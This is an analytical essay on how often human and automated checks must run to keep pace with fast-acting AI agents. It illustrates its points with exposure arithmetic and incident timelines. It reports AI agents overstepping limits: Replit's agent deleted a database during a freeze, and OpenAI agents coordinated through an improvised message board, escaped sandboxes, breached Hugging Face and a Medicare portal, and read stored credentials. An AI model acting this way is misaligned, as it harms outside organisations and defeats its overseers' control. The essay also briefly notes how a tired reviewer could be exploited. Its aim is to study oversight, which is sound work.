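# Matching the frequency of safety checks to the speed of automated decisions in AI systems

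## What it means for checks to keep pace with decisions

Organisations increasingly give AI systems work that consists of many small decisions, such as which supplier to write to, which file to change or which invoice to pay. The system carries out each decision itself and moves on to the next. People's checks on these systems range from approving single steps to reading a quarterly report, and many of these habits date from work done at human speed. If checks happen far less often than decisions, a mistake can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks, or later steps can build on it. Checks keep pace with decisions when the number of steps that can follow an unnoticed mistake stays under a limit set in advance, however fast the system runs.

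### Agents, actions and checks

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article on the European Union's AI Act, defines agents as systems that act independently towards complex goals "with only limited human oversight". Under that definition, there is always some gap between what an agent does and what people check.

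An *action* is one step that an agent decides on and carries out, and it is the unit for counting decisions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, describe the cycle that produces actions. The model works out a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and uses it to choose the following step, so the result of a wrong action feeds into the next choice. Zhu and Cai also separate the model from its *harness*, the software around it that manages its tools, memory and permissions. A firm can put spending limits, approval gates and monitors in the harness, so it can change how often it checks an agent without changing the model.

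A *check* is any examination of an agent's plans, actions or results that can lead to a stop or a correction. A log that nobody reads is not a check, nor is a dashboard with no way to halt anything. Zhu and Cai add that a check should compare the actual state of the world with what the person or institution behind the agent wanted, not just rely on the same model's assessment of whether it succeeded. For a payment, that means looking at the bank's record as well as the agent's message that the invoice is settled.

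A *blocking check* is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. For example, a payment might wait until a check clears it. *After-the-fact review* examines an action that has already taken effect, and it is called *periodic review* when it follows a calendar (daily, quarterly, yearly). *Safety checklist*, one practitioner's template for people who deploy agents, calls for a documented review schedule, at minimum "on major changes and quarterly". The template is a fair example of periodic review, though a single template is poor evidence of what firms do.

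A blocking check can prevent a harmful action, but it makes the agent wait, and if the checker is slow the agent loses most of the speed that made it worth having. After-the-fact review avoids this delay, but it can only reverse the action, if that is possible, and limit what follows. That may be enough for a badly worded email to a supplier, but not for graver harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical paper on the risks of very capable AI, argues that severe risks must be addressed before they cause harm in the world. The same reasoning applies to smaller harms that can't be undone.

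### A person in the loop and a person on the loop

Two common phrases describe the human's role. With a *human in the loop*, a person acts as a blocking check, approving each action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the agent acts without waiting, while a person watches and can intervene. Zhu and Cai describe much the same roles more plainly as approval, monitoring and takeover.

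Supervision also comes in degrees. A speaker in an OpenAI Forum talk illustrated this with cars. The driver of an ordinary car has to hold the wheel and work the pedals all the time, but a car with "level three" automation may not need that in specific situations, such as highway driving. The person is still present, but the car needs less direct supervision to reach its goal.

The comparison is useful only up to a point, because a driver watches one car, while a person on the loop may be watching many agents at once. By the time they have read and understood one action, others have gone through. Zhu and Cai warn against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control". The button helps only if the person has time to notice the problem, reach the button and stop the agent before too much has happened.

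### Counting what happens before a stop

The worked example from here on is an invented firm with illustrative numbers. Its agents order goods and pay suppliers around the clock. Together they take 100,000 actions a day, or about 1.16 a second. Ten of those 100,000 actions are harmful, or one in 10,000.

The firm's actions serve 200 goals and 2,000 subgoals, an average of 500 actions per goal and 50 per subgoal. A *subgoal* is an intermediate aim that an agent sets itself on the way to the goal it was given. If the goal is to restock a warehouse, a subgoal might be to get three quotes for packing tape. The day's actions include 400 payments, or one in every 250 actions. One person can review 180 items a day, which is fewer than one in 500 of the actions.

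*Detection delay* is the time from an error to the moment someone or something notices it. *Exposure* is the number of actions taken between the error and the moment someone or something stops the system. At a steady pace of work the two are linked by a simple product:

exposure = actions per second × (detection delay in seconds + seconds needed to stop)

Suppose the firm reviews its agents every midnight, and an agent makes an error just after a review. The next review is almost 24 hours away, so up to 100,000 actions can follow before the agents are stopped. If the error comes at a random time of day, the average is about 50,000. If a monitor instead detects the error within ten seconds and halting the agents takes another five, up to about 17 actions can follow, at 1.16 actions a second.

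| Time from error to stop | Actions in that time (illustrative firm) |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | about 17 |
| 1 minute | about 69 |
| 1 hour | about 4,200 |
| 1 day | 100,000 |
| 1 quarter (91 days) | 9.1 million |
| 1 year | 36.5 million |

The gap between the daily review and the 15-second stop is a factor of 5,760, the number of 15-second intervals in a day, regardless of how many actions a firm's agents take. The number of actions that get through does depend on their pace, and the figures here assume that the agents work evenly through the day and night. If the same 100,000 actions fell within an eight-hour day, about 52 of them would get through in 15 seconds.

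The number of harmful actions in a given exposure depends on whether the errors are related. If the firm's ten daily errors are unrelated, a full day of exposure contains about ten harmful actions and 99,990 harmless ones. But if an agent misreads a price list and uses the wrong price in every later order, the harm grows with the exposure. Real agents do make repeated errors. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic's Claude model, running an office vending machine, kept selling metal cubes below cost. A firm can't know beforehand which kind of error it will get, so it has reason to treat exposure as the room an error has to spread rather than as a count of harmful actions.

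The table also assumes that the review finds the error. If a daily review misses the error, it continues until a later review catches it. A reviewer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer, whether a person or a program, lets through. If the miss rate is above zero, the 100,000 in the daily row is no longer a maximum.

*Spacing* is the number of actions between one check and the next. The daily review has a spacing of 100,000, while a check at the end of every subgoal would have an average spacing of 50. Counting in actions rather than time shows whether checks keep pace when the agents speed up. If the firm's volume doubles to 200,000 actions a day, a check every 50 actions keeps the same spacing, but the spacing of the midnight review doubles without anyone deciding that it should. How far apart the checks can safely be is a separate calculation that requires both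 the cost of an error and the cost of a check.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar problem among regulators. They argue that existing mechanisms for intermittent oversight do not give regulators suitable tools to oversee agents or intervene when necessary. This is an argument about how institutions work, not a measurement, so it gives no figure for how often anyone should check. It still suggests that a firm whose checks fall behind its agents' decisions shouldn't count on regulators to catch errors sooner.

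### The speed of decisions is not the speed of progress

Speed here means the number of actions a system takes per second, not how quickly new models outdo old ones, although people who say that AI is moving too fast for oversight may mean either. The illustrative firm's exposure doubles if its old model goes from 100,000 actions a day to 200,000, but stays the same if a new model that is twice as capable still takes 100,000.

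Speed can cause problems even when AI systems become no more capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes in a footnote that automating only what people can already do could lead to results qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish, if the systems run at much larger scales and speeds.

Kwa and colleagues, whose work Zhu and Cai discuss, use a popular measure of AI progress called *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Zhu and Cai argue that a four-hour horizon does not mean an agent can safely be left alone for four hours, because the human's time is a stand-in for the task's complexity and many real uses demand a success rate above 50%. At the illustrative firm, four unattended hours would amount to nearly 17,000 actions.

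Progress in AI models also affects checks, but more slowly. A better model may make fewer errors, or errors that are harder for a reviewer to spot. A change of model is therefore a good time to review the whole system of checks, but it doesn't determine what the firm should do between one action and the next.

### The proposal, and where it comes from

The proposal to be tested would tie checks to the work instead of the calendar, with one check at each goal or subgoal and another at each payment. An *automated reviewer*, software (often another AI model) that checks an agent's actions without a person, would do most of the checking. People would then review a random share of the actions it had passed, which is called *random human sampling*.

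With the illustrative numbers, checking every goal, subgoal and payment takes 2,600 checks a day, or one for roughly every 38 actions. One person's 180 reviews would cover about 7% of them, so the proposal relies on software. That reliance is also the part most open to doubt. Zhu and Cai report that using several agents brings correlated failures as well as specialisation, and a reviewer that tends to fail in the same places as the agent it reviews will pass the errors that most need catching. The random samples are meant to expose these shared failures, if they are large enough.

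Craig Kaplan is an obvious candidate for the proposal's author. The podcast *AI and You* introduces him as founder and chief executive of iQ Company, a firm focused on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. In the company's white paper *Safe and Profitable SuperIntelligence*, Kaplan (2024) claims that his design "remains safe even when humans can no longer keep pace". The design is a network of many AI agents. Each agent may be a black box, but the agents work together through shared, explicit structures that people can inspect and audit. Kaplan compares this to the way a society regulates what people do without having to examine what goes on in each brain. Humans also take part in the network, and they and their agents vote on its ethics. He also says that the design has mechanisms to police bad agents that are faster and more intelligent than humans.

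The white paper doesn't place a check at a goal, a subgoal or a payment. Kaplan comes somewhat closer in *Safe and Responsible SuperIntelligence with Dr. Craig Kaplan*, an interview by Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague. He says that once agents think thousands of times faster than people can follow, some agents can watch the others, and that the architecture can also send a system through checks "as it thinks", but he doesn't say at which points. iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists ten pending patent applications on AI, with abstracts of a few sentences at most that don't specify where checks happen either. The full applications may be more specific.

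Kaplan doesn't deserve sole credit for the general idea of machines watching machines. His white paper describes companies that already use one AI system to police another, under the name Constitutional AI, and he criticises them for handing responsibility for safety to other AIs. His answer in the interview also relies on AI agents, though alongside visible rules and human participants. None of these texts contains the particular combination of goal, subgoal and payment checks with software review and human sampling, so it is best to treat it as a proposal with no established author.

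Kaplan is also promoting his own company's designs. According to iQ Company's *Consulting*, the basic designs are free and the company charges a select group of organisations for advice on them. His claim may still be true, but the white paper reports no test of the design with agents running faster than people can follow. He does cite a hedge fund that ranked in the top ten in 2018 with the help of his earlier system for pooling many people's judgements, but investment returns are weak evidence of how soon a network of agents would catch a harmful action. An auditable record doesn't ensure that checks happen in time either, since an auditor could use it to reconstruct an error perfectly but do so 100,000 actions too late.

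## How long real failures ran before they were stopped

Accounts of an incident usually give one duration, such as 45 minutes or nine days. That single number combines the time when nobody knew about the problem with the time when somebody knew and the system kept running. More frequent checks shorten only the time before anyone knows, so the total is a poor guide to what would have helped. It is more useful to put five moments in order:

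- The *first wrong action* is the earliest action that the system should not have taken.
- The *first available signal* is the earliest alert, error message or observation that could have warned someone at the time, whether or not anyone took notice.
- *Detection* is the moment someone or something notices the problem.
- The *stop* is the moment the wrong actions can no longer continue.
- *Disclosure* is the moment the operator tells the people affected, or the public.

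The time between detecting a failure and stopping it is separate from the detection delay. In the exposure formula, this time is the "seconds needed to stop", although in real cases it can last for days. Disclosure matters most when outsiders have to do some of the repair.

A signal counts as available only if it existed at the time, so a monitor built after the incident doesn't qualify. A signal can also come before the first wrong action.

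Three faults can let a failure run longer. In *late detection*, nobody notices the failure in time. In *ignored detection*, a signal arrives but leads to no action. In *missing authority to stop*, people know about the failure, but nobody has the power or the instructions to halt the system, and nothing halts it automatically. Excessive permissions are a separate problem because they can make even the first wrong action disastrous.

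Late detection's contribution to the delay is the part that would have disappeared if a perfect monitor had noticed the first wrong action instantly and everything else had stayed the same.

The table applies the five moments to a stockbroker's trading system, a coding agent made by Replit, and three incidents involving OpenAI's agents. These failures aren't typical, because they became public only by being large, embarrassing or under investigation. A mistake that a monitor catches in ten seconds rarely gets a report.

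| Case | First wrong action | First available signal | Detection | Stop | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | August 1, about 9:30 a.m. | August 1, 8:01 a.m. | about 9:30 a.m. | about 45 minutes later | not in the regulator's order |
| Replit, 2025 | July | no time known | no time known | no time known | no time known |
| OpenAI's package server, 2026 | June 26 | late May | June 27 | July 5 | July 6, to the software's developer |
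| Hugging Face, 2026 | July 11 | late May | by July 16 (Hugging Face), July 19 (OpenAI) | July 19–20 | July 21, by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | June 18 | no time known | by August 12 | September 15 | September 10, to the government |

### Knight Capital: no way to stop

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its failure involved an order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router did not use AI, but it acted far faster than people could follow. This account is based on an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which reconstructs the morning of the failure in unusual detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

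In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran its order router and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, so a defective old function stayed on that server. On August 1, the function began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

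An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, before the first wrong trade. The e-mails named the router and described an error, but nobody acted on them. This was ignored detection, although "ignored" is somewhat unfair to the staff, because Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts and people generally didn't read them when they arrived.

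When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The detection delay was close to zero, but the trading went on for 45 minutes. The monitoring screen showed the positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high. It was also not connected to the router, so it could not stop new orders. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to them.

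An automatic cut-off could have prevented nearly all of the 45 minutes of unwanted trading, while even a perfect monitor would barely have shortened it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to any automatic control. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold. If they had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, after about 1,200 of the 4 million trades. They surely didn't grow that evenly, and such a tight cut-off might also have halted trading on ordinary days. But at the same even pace, a cut-off at $200 million would still have stopped the router in under a minute and a half.

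More frequent periodic reviews would probably not have helped, because Knight never considered in its reviews whether the router itself might malfunction. It did review its controls, as a trading rule required. The SEC pointed to a much simpler safeguard, a second person checking the installation, which could have prevented the incident.

### OpenAI's package server: an alert without a stop

In 2026 OpenAI used an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, and could fetch software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note on that server for other agents on May 12. By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity around that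 time.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents continued until the volume of their activity crashed the server late on July 4. Another alert followed on July 5, and OpenAI took the server offline that day.

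The run continued for nine days after the first wrong action, and eight of those days came after detection. Even a perfect monitor would have saved only one day. This was also ignored detection, but unlike with Knight's unread e-mails, people read the alert, investigated it and got much of the explanation right. They may have let the run continue because OpenAI had built the evaluation to make agents attack software, and the agents appeared to be attacking something. Reviewers who expect strange behaviour need a clear rule for when it is strange enough to stop the run.

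OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June 27 alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if someone had classed the alert as severe. The illustrative firm would log about 2,100 actions in 30 minutes, compared with 800,000 in eight days.

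The stop on July 5 didn't last long either. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, even though an internal team had watched an agent use it in late May. A timeline is therefore more useful if it records who noticed a problem as well as when, because the exposure keeps growing if that person can't stop the system and doesn't reach someone who can.

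### Hugging Face: monitors that were switched off

In the next failure, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, although OpenAI could redact non-public information.

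About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a new message board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or about one every six seconds. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The attack probably involved at least tens of thousands of actions, though the total is hard to determine. Hugging Face's investigators worked from a log of more than 17,000 events, according to the news site SecurityBrief UK, but neither that log nor the count of messages covers everything the agents did.

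Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company says it did so earlier that week, largely with its own AI. It could defend its own systems but couldn't switch off someone else's agents. OpenAI didn't yet know the agents were its own, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

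OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, linked them to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and disclosed its involvement on July 21. It did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25, and it shut down one more version from the same family on July 29.

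OpenAI intervened too late to end the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the activity had already dropped on July 12, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack wasn't producing what the agents were looking for. The attack might have lasted longer if OpenAI had given the agents more time for their tasks.

More frequent checks could have made a large difference here. OpenAI had an important kind of monitor, which reads a model's *chain of thought* (the written reasoning it produces as it works), but didn't run it on these evaluations at all. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI is judging its own system, and it had already used lessons from this incident to improve its monitors, so the claim may overstate how well they would have done at the time.

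For this failure, a daily check of the right material could have been frequent enough. More than two days passed between the first message on the new board and the break-in early on July 11, so a person who read a sample of the agents' transcripts each morning would have had two chances to stop the run, on July 9 and July 10. That person would have needed to recognise the danger, which is a big assumption given the decision of June 27, and would have needed permission to act on it.

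### The Medicare portal: four delays in a row

The Medicare case had much milder consequences and unfolded over a much longer time. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian technology news site Information Age reconstructed the events from e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament. It reported that the access took place at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, which was still June 18 in the United States.

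OpenAI told the same site that the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, as described in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company's review found no evidence that anyone's patient records had been accessed. The government also called the impact low. Still, about 88 days passed before the agency took the portal offline:

| Stage | Time taken |
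|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | up to 54 days |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's e-mail to the agency | at least 29 days |
| From the e-mail to the agency's first look at it | 35.5 hours |
| From that first look to the portal going offline | just over 4 days |

Only the first of these delays came from late detection. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. A daily review of the previous day's runs could have cut the 54 days to about one if it had caught the incident, but it couldn't have prevented the access, which was over within about an hour. Preventing it would have required a blocking check or tighter limits on what the agent could do to other people's websites.

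About a third of the total passed between OpenAI recording the incident and telling the agency. No extra check on the agent could have shortened that part. OpenAI's e-mail went to an inbox for security tips that the agency's staff examined in a "daily sweep". It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, but the staff didn't look at it until 2:12 p.m. on September 11, about a day and a half later.

The stop on September 15 was when the agency shut off the vulnerable portal, long after the agent had finished. Until someone repaired the weakness or closed the portal, another intruder could presumably have exploited the same weakness. A timeline of an incident like this should show both when the agent finished and when the opening it found was closed.

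### Replit: one action was enough

Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service, during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the deletion in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, a paper on where AI systems need human judgement, to argue that checks on long tasks must come before actions that people can't undo. They don't give any times for the deletion, but the times hardly matter in this case.

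The deletion took only one action. Even if the illustrative firm reviewed every action immediately after it took effect (a spacing of one), it would learn about a deletion only once the data was gone. A backup might limit the damage, but more reviews after the fact wouldn't. The agent was evidently able to delete the database, though it wasn't authorised to. A freeze that exists only as an instruction depends on the agent following it. If the firm removes the agent's ability to delete, it doesn't have to rely on the agent's obedience or a reviewer's speed.

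Quick detection is also of limited help here. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines this as automated monitoring that flags anomalies as an agent works and either halts the agent or alerts a person. How much an agent needs it depends on the stakes of its actions, whether people can reverse them and what the agent's design allows it to do. The paper lists deleting data and making financial transactions as irreversible, and recommends controls before such actions as well as during them. The illustrative firm's 400 daily payments are therefore in the same class as Replit's deletion, however quickly the firm's monitors work.

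### Rehearsing a timeline before a failure

A firm can draw up the same timeline before a real failure by planting a harmless error in a test system and timing the response. Li and colleagues argue that whoever signs off on an AI system's work needs the evidence, time and power to act. A rehearsal quickly shows whether the person on call has all three.

Suppose the illustrative firm plants a wrong price in a copy of its ordering system. The monitor flags it after ten seconds. The employee on call opens the alert 20 minutes later and needs five minutes to understand it, then spends 45 minutes finding a manager who is allowed to halt the agents. The whole response lasts just over 70 minutes, during which the real system would take about 4,900 actions.

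The firm would prevent about ten of those actions by buying a monitor ten times faster, and more than 3,000 by letting the employee on call halt the agents without asking permission.

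## How many decisions people can review

Even an employee with full authority to stop the agents has to see a wrong action before stopping it. At the illustrative firm, one person reviews 180 items in an eight-hour day, or one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds without a break. Dividing the number of items to review that day by 180 and rounding up gives the number of reviewers the firm needs on duty.

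| What people review | Items a day | Reviewers on duty (illustrative firm) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 556 |
| Every goal, subgoal and payment | 2,600 | 15 |
| 1% of actions | 1,000 | 6 |
| Every payment | 400 | 3 |

The agents also work at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days out of seven, reviewing every action takes about 780 employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. If the agents have to wait for approval, some reviewers must also work at night.

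Even these figures assume that reviewers do nothing but review. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models human attention as a queue, also counts the time people spend repairing errors that slipped through. If the firm's reviewers spent one hour in eight on such repairs, each would review about 157 items, and full review would take about 635 people on duty.

### Why a backlog grows without limit

Tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus the new items, minus the items that people review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors are costly, puts this as a formula:

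Q(t+1) = max(0, Q(t) + A(t) − K)

Q is the review work waiting, A is the work that arrives in a period, and K is the most that reviewers can do in that period. If A stays above K on average, Q grows over time without limit. Overtime can clear a temporary surge, but reviewers would have to work overtime permanently to keep up with a permanent excess.

Six reviewers can handle 1,080 items a day, enough to review 1% of the illustrative firm's actions. Suppose the agents' volume doubles to 200,000 actions a day and the firm keeps reviewing 1%. Then 2,000 items arrive each day, and the backlog grows by 920 a day, reaching 27,600 after 30 days. By Little's law, the wait is the backlog divided by the number of items reviewed per day. An item that joins the queue at that point therefore waits about 26 days, during which the agents take another 5.1 million actions.

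The firm could keep the same six reviewers and let the reviewed share fall to about 0.54%. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that when demand for review keeps growing at a compound rate and capacity doesn't, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of items that people review falls towards zero.

Waits also become long before the reviewers reach full capacity. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, models the actions that wait for human approval with a standard queue in which items arrive at random and take varying times to review. With one reviewer, the average wait before a review begins is

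wait = (λ/μ) ÷ (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of items arriving per day and μ is the number the reviewer can handle. If μ is 180 and all the items arrive during an eight-hour day, 150 items a day means an average wait of about 13 minutes. At 170 items it's 45 minutes, and at 175 it's more than an hour and a half. The reviewer can't save up the idle minutes of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. A few unusually long reviews make matters worse, because everything behind them waits as well.

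*SARC* treats human review as too slow when the expected wait is longer than the time in which people can still undo the action. If nobody can review the action in that time, the system must refuse it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers may spend less time on each item to clear the backlog, which keeps the queue short but makes the checks worse.

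### How well people review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny. Much of the evidence for it comes from vehicles. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that flight-simulator studies recorded error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have checked the information that exposed the fault. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and flying a plane or supervising a car is very different from reviewing a list of purchase orders. Still, they give reason to doubt that people will catch an error just because it's in front of them.

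*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly tested how well people supervise agents. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action separately let through 96 of the 238 actions that overreached (40.3%). Exhaustion is an unlikely explanation, since each person had only 18 decisions to make. Some may have thought the extra actions were helpful, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness alone.

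Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for whether the system should allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, such as spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved everything one by one. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and having fewer prompts didn't make people more careful with the ones that remained. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

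Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment on permission prompts in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

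The decline fits the idea that vigilance fades, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing approval prompts with software, so it had an interest in finding that people did badly. Even so, about five in six of the testers who were shown the command early missed it, before they'd had much time to get tired.

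If the illustrative firm hired all 556 reviewers and they caught harmful actions at the same 13.6% rate, they would catch between one and two of the day's ten, and each catch would take roughly 400 days of human work. A purchase order may be easier to judge than a computer command, so the real catch rate could be much higher. But the job is also more monotonous than the experiment. A reviewer would reach the fiftieth item a little over two hours into the day and would see a harmful action about once every 56 working days.

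### What approval rates can reveal

Anthropic also says that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't show that they approve carelessly. At the illustrative firm, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. To find out whether people are checking, a firm needs to know how many harmful actions they stop, which it can measure by planting some.

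The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling. This isn't a direct measure of caution either, since a user may reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different approach. But it suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with the fortieth command needed to carry it out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. A long record of approvals may therefore result more from deadlines than from trust in the agent.

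User review can also fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, which would be a problem even for a well-rested reviewer. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

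Many people respond to constant prompts by turning them off. Anthropic says that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Its earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5%. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention, though the figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

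Sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe if that person's attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when judging the actions that mattered.

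Turan says this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from observing people. The model also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among dozens of harmless ones. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which seems optimistic given how Anthropic's testers performed. A firm can't use the simulation to decide how many items to send reviewers, but the result is a good reason to test whether their catch rate falls as their workload rises.

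### A company that doubled its output

The best long-term evidence comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Output meant the number of *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code) that the company *merged* (accepted into the code). The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request usually bundles many of an agent's actions, so reviewing one is closer to checking a finished piece of work than to approving a single step.

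By April 2026, pull requests per active developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level. He et al.'s main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at about 1.5 times, but reviewers had to handle the whole increase. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
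| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row, combined with the growth in volume, means that the number of pull requests no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled nearly all the extra load with quick approvals. An approval without a comment can still follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write.

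Yet the usual signs of quality barely moved. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that *reverted* (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. These measures can't establish that much of the old human review was unnecessary, though that may be partly true.

The merge rate is the weaker of the two, because it records the decisions of the reviewers in question. If they become more lenient, the rate stays high even though they are merging more bad code. The rate also wasn't completely steady, since the share of pull requests that the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. That rise could reflect worse proposals, stricter reviewers or more abandoned work.

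Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review, when a bad change has had a chance to cause trouble. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes than new features in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, and found no significant difference. A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in one of these measures, but an undiscovered security hole or code that becomes harder to maintain over several years would not. People also often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it.

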